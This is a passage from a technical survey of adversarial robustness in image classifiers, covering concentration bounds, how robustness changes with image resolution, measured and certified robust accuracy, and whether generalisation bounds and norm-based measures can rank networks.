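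Dohmatob interprets MNIST differently. He attacked a convolutional network with 98% clean accuracy and found that its accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply as the $\ell_\infty$ budget grew, as in his theorem. This is weak evidence for concentration, because accuracy falls in the same way whenever most images are at similar distances from the decision boundary.

According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, three later studies also estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues published the first in 2019. Prescott, Zhang and Evans used half-spaces in 2021, and Zhang and Evans accounted for uncertain labels in 2022. All three studies used small images, and none examined how concentration changes with resolution.

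Concentration can be weak in a space with thousands of dimensions if the data vary in far fewer. Suppose inputs have a fixed typical norm but vary in only $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, equally in each. Then 99% of inputs lie within $4.65/\sqrt k$ times the norm of any error region that contains 1% of inputs. This distance is 8% of the norm for $k=3{,}072$ but 47% for $k=100$, so the bound depends on the intrinsic dimension $k$ rather than on $d$. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) makes the same point and suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension and, if necessary, reducing it. On MNIST, the first 100 directions account for most of the variation.

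### Classes confined to small regions

In *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal reversed the inevitability argument. They showed that if a classifier is robust, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with $d$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised. Localisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes may occupy small regions right next to each other. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

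By the cube theorem, the points that are safe at budget $\varepsilon$ have a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$, so a class can be mostly safe only if most of it lies within a set that small. For 3,072 coordinates and $\varepsilon=1.74$, which corresponds to a root mean square change of $8/255$ per coordinate, the bound is about 0.0007% of the cube's volume. This necessary condition is mild, because a class would satisfy it by keeping just 18 of its 3,072 pixel values in one half of their range.

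Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on three collections of images: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, classified by generator. For each class, they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They report $\lambda=-\ln(\text{volume})/d$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller box.

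| Image size | Seeds, average $\lambda$ | Food | AI generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 64 by 64 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| 96 by 96 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |

For $\lambda=1.53$, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous unless the attacker can change pixel values by a root mean square of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that would destroy the image. Their theorem is correct, but it gives no useful bound for data like these.

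The growth of $\lambda$ with image size is less certain. The seed and food collections have only 300 and 500 originals per class, so the study flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed them to make at least 30,000 images per class and fill out the box. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates, so a sample of this size has almost no spread in many directions, whatever the true distribution is. This makes the box too small, especially at higher resolutions. Correcting for this would reduce $\lambda$, but the condition for robustness at $8/255$ requires a $\lambda$ of only about 0.003.

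### Higher resolution in practice

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then asked whether larger images are easier to attack. They shrank large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the content stayed the same across sizes. Previous comparisons had mostly used datasets with different contents, such as MNIST and ImageNet, or had enlarged small images.

They trained four architectures at each resolution, each in an ordinary version and three versions defended by adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. Across three datasets, this made 192 networks. They then used a PGD attack to search for the smallest perturbation that would change each correct prediction. The table gives the perturbation size, converted from mean squared error, that was enough to change 90% of these predictions for the most robust network at each resolution.

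| Data | Root mean square change, 64 pixels per side | 400 pixels per side | $\ell_2$ distance, 64 pixels per side | 400 pixels per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| AI generators | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

Larger images were easier to attack per pixel on all three datasets, with the mean squared error needed for an attack falling by factors of about 6, 15 and 23. The same networks became harder to attack when measured by total $\ell_2$ distance, which grew by factors of 2.7, 1.6 and 1.3 because the 400-pixel-wide images have 39 times as many coordinates. If robustness had kept pace with image size, as it did for adversarially trained networks on enlarged MNIST, the $\ell_2$ distance would have grown by a factor of 6.25.

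Part of the decline may come from the adversarial training. The training attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If this size is an $\ell_2$ length, as is usual for such attacks, no training perturbation could have an $\ell_2$ norm above 2. This allows a root mean square change of 4.6/255 on the smallest images but only 0.7/255 on the largest, so the networks for large images were trained against smaller changes per pixel. However, networks trained without adversarial examples show the same trend. For one of these, a 50-layer residual network on the food images, the necessary mean squared error fell by a factor of about eight.

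Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also consider targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. They extend the cube theorem to show that the extra perturbation these attacks need becomes negligible in high dimension if every label covers a fixed share of the cube and class densities stay bounded. Their own measurements of localisation contradict the second assumption. In their experiments, targeted attacks on the food images needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones at the lowest resolution and 2.6 times at the highest. For the AI generators, the ratio rose from 3.5 at the lowest resolution to 3.9 at the highest.

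Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The networks seem to be responsible, judging by the averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues. A classifier for 256 by 256 pixel images can average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to a classifier for 64 by 64 pixel images. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation, so the combined classifier is at least as robust per pixel as the small one is on averaged images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their images by interpolation, which differs slightly from averaging, but the argument holds whatever the images contain. Higher resolution therefore cannot lower the best achievable robustness per pixel, although it evidently lowers the robustness that current training methods achieve.

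## Checking the bounds against measured robustness

### Current robust and certified accuracy

The table gives leading results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The first row is from the April 2026 leaderboard of RobustBench, the collection of robust models that Bai and colleagues tested. The other two attack results are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the certified results are from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

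| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Attack |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Attack |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Attack |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Certificate |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certificate |
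| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certificate |

In the first row, the leading CIFAR-10 network fails under attack on at least 26.3% of test images. An upper bound on its adversarial risk can therefore be informative only if it lies between about 0.26 and 0.9, the risk of a constant classifier. The norm-based PAC-Bayesian bound for an adversarially trained VGG-19 was about 60 billion.

The figures in the second and third rows may be too high, because they are raw AutoAttack results for networks that use a defence called MeanSparse. An attack adapted to this defence lowered the accuracy of a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ from 75.28% to 73.10%. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

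Hu and colleagues certify predictions by building 1-Lipschitz networks, in which moving the input an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $r$. The difference between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, so a prediction with margin $\gamma$ cannot change within a distance of $\gamma/\sqrt2$. A margin of 0.6 is therefore enough for the budget of 0.42. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes only one evaluation of the network.

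Randomised smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images, although its guarantees hold only with high probability. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. It also requires far more computation. For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image, a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

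Certificates at $8/255$ can be tight, but only for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network from 2020 on the leaderboard has certificates for 32.24% of test images and withstands AutoAttack on 32.64%. The certified share is low because the network itself is weak, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, and not because the certificates are loose.

Poor generalisation accounts for much of the remaining risk. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and found robust generalisation gaps from 0 to 70 percentage points under ten-step PGD. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none withstood it on more than 65% of test images. More data helps certified networks. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set, the certified accuracy of a network with 256 million parameters rose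 from 43.3% to 54.9% at a budget of 0.42.

### Can a loose bound rank networks?

A bound that is too large by a constant factor, even a factor of a million, still ranks networks correctly. Kim and colleagues tested whether the quantities in such bounds rank networks by their robust generalisation gap. They varied eight training choices, including the architecture, the form of adversarial training and the use of early stopping, and computed 17 measures on the training images. They then compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

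| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar training loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Distance of weights from initialisation | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Average margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Sharpness (rise in loss at the worst nearby weights) | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
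| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The product of spectral norms, a central factor in the norm-based PAC-Bayesian bounds, ordered only about 43% of pairs of networks correctly. Frobenius norms ordered about 68% correctly among networks with the same architecture. They did worse across architectures because the product includes more norms for deeper networks. Kim and colleagues tested norms and margins separately, so a complete bound that combines them might rank networks better.

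The bounds contain $1/\gamma$, so larger margins should go with smaller gaps if nothing else changes. Instead, networks with larger average margins tended to have larger gaps. The paper's list of key findings gives this correlation as negative, but its results show a positive one. Much of the effect is arithmetic, because a large average margin means few training errors under attack. No network exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images, so any training robustness above that level could only widen the gap. Among networks with similar training loss, the correlation fell to 0.13. The inverse of the tenth-percentile margin had a positive correlation with the gap (0.35), as the bounds predict.

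Sharpness was almost unrelated to the gap. Without early stopping, flatter networks even tended to have larger gaps. One flatness measure, computed on attacked images, had a correlation of 0.59 with the gap, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to how well it separates robust networks from non-robust ones.

The input gradient was the best indicator of the gap among networks with similar training loss. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, even though a larger gradient makes a network more sensitive to small attacks. This can happen because a network that withstands few attacks even on its training images has a small gap.

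Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench models. The relationships for margins and input gradients held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The product of Frobenius norms had correlations of only 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

Studies without an attacker have found similar problems. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures across many training settings and found none that ranked networks reliably in all of them. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that a useful measure should be as stable as test error when the training settings change slightly. It also examines a bound based on the functions a network can represent, which is stable but cannot reflect how the training procedure affects generalisation.

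*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods using 229 networks on seven datasets. Adversarial training made networks more robust to both worst-case and random perturbations, but it reduced clean accuracy and increased generalisation error. Networks trained with methods designed for random perturbations had smaller generalisation errors but withstood fewer attacks. Choosing the method with the smallest generalisation error would therefore often mean choosing the less robust network.

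Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound from algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss changes when one training example is replaced. After $T$ training steps, their bound on the gap is

$$\frac1m+\frac{2a^2+m\,ab}{c\,(m-1)}\,T,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the smoothness of the network and $b$ increases with the attacker's budget. The formula agrees with the observation that robust overfitting worsens late in training. But as $m$ grows, the bound approaches $abT/c$ and not zero. If all the smoothness constants are 1, this limit is about $1.3T$ even without an attacker, so the bound does not show that enough data would close the gap.

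### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that the method of proof is itself at fault, so the poor rankings might not be due only to theorists choosing the wrong norms. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of 1 until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the training set grew, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, but two leading norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At those rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

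The usual remedy for a loose uniform convergence bound is to restrict it to the classifiers that training can produce. Nagarajan and Kolter restrict the class as far as possible by discarding an unlikely fraction $\delta$ of training sets and keeping only the classifiers that training produces from the rest. The bound must still cover the difference between each classifier's true error and its error on every remaining training set, including sets that did not produce it.

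Their linear example shows how even this bound can fail. The first coordinate of each input is $2y/\sqrt m$, which determines the label $y=\pm1$. The other $d$ coordinates are Gaussian noise with variance $32/d$ each. The learner's weight vector is the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the training set, which is the averaging rule from the two-Gaussian example up to scale. Let $m=1{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$.

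| Input | Margin from the first coordinate | Margin from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, with standard deviation 1 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 |

The classifier errs on only about 0.004% of new examples, but if the noise in every training example is reversed, it gets them all wrong. The reversed training set is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Discarding at most a quarter of all training sets therefore leaves some pairs of original and reversed sets intact. So some classifier with almost no true error is wrong on every example in a remaining set, and the bound must be close to 1.

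Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives an equally likely training set. The network misclassified every point in that set, even though its error on random test points fell as the original training set grew.

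### Which adversarial bounds the argument affects

The argument applies to the kind of reasoning behind the Rademacher bounds, the norm-based PAC-Bayesian bounds and the entropy-integral bounds for Wasserstein balls. PAC-Bayesian bounds limit only how far the true error exceeds the training error, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayesian bounds for a fixed trained network still fail in the same examples. Bounds for Gibbs classifiers and compressed networks can avoid the problem because they apply to a modified classifier. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a good bound, but uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier. The argument does not affect held-out bounds or lower bounds that hold for every classifier.

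These examples concern errors without an attacker, and an attacker with a large enough budget changes the conclusion. In the linear example, the weight vector has a length of about 190, so an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.05 can lower every margin by 9.5. This causes errors on almost all new examples, which have margins of about 4, but on no training examples, which have margins of about 36. The robust generalisation gap is then almost 1, so a vacuous bound describes it correctly. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would withstand this attack. With a budget of 0.005, the learned classifier's adversarial risk is only about 0.1%, so the original argument still applies.

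The attacker thus exploits the same noise weights that make uniform convergence fail. Adversarial training may suppress these weights, since an attack on a linear classifier subtracts $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the weights from every margin. Training against this attack works much like adding an explicit penalty on the weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still succeed when training includes such a penalty.

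Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that uniform convergence can still be useful as one step of a proof. They apply it to a simpler stand-in for the learned classifier, then separately bound the difference between the two classifiers' errors. This explains why the learned classifier generalises in an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not contradict the classical result that learning requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the classical result is about when a class is learnable at all, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution. Montasser and colleagues' improper learner also succeeds on classes for which choosing the classifier with the lowest robust training error fails.

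### Why bound risk from the training data?

A held-out test is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound, but it leaves less data for training. Suppose a learner sets aside 12,000 of 60,000 examples and the error falls like $m^{-0.43}$, as in the MNIST experiment. Training on the remaining 48,000 raises the error by about 10%, say from 5% to 5.5%. The held-out slack at 95% confidence is 0.011. A training-data bound would therefore need a slack below about 0.016 to give a better guarantee, and none of the bounds for neural networks under attack comes close. The case for training-data bounds is stronger when data is scarce, as in Campi and colleagues' regression examples.

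*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) appears to show that bounds computed from training data can also work at large scale when there is no attacker. The paper divides the input space into regions and reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3. The slack in the paper's computable bound depends on how many training examples fall in each region, but not on the network. With 1.2 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the slack is about 0.26 at 95% confidence.

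This bound cannot hold for every trained network. A classifier that memorises the training labels and errs everywhere else has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1, but the formula would limit its true error to 0.26. The proof fixes the trained model and then treats the training examples as independent of it, even though the model was fitted to them. The reported values, including 0.579 for an ImageNet classifier with a test error of 0.302, are therefore not guarantees when the bound uses the model's own training data.

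A training-data bound could also help researchers choose among models. A learner can minimise a PAC-Bayesian bound without a validation set. But held-out data can also be used to compare many models, since the slack grows only slowly with their number, provided that nobody used the test results to design them. Researchers have compared models on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, so a bound that does not use those images would be a valuable check. The correlation studies suggest that current norms and flatness measures are too unreliable for this purpose.

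The strongest reason is explanation. A held-out test can show that a network is robust on new images, but not why training made it so. Nagarajan and Kolter list what a bound should do to explain generalisation:

- be small, ideally below 1;
- change with width and depth as the real error does;
- apply to the network that training produced, without modification;
- increase when more of the training labels are random;
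- shrink with more data as fast as the real error does.

In 2019, they knew of no bound that met all five criteria. The norm-based adversarial bounds apply to the trained network but are far above 1. Mustafa and colleagues' bounds for smoothed Gibbs classifiers are small, but they apply to a modified network and rely on a prior learned from up to 70% of the training data. They therefore don't explain why training on that data produced a robust network.
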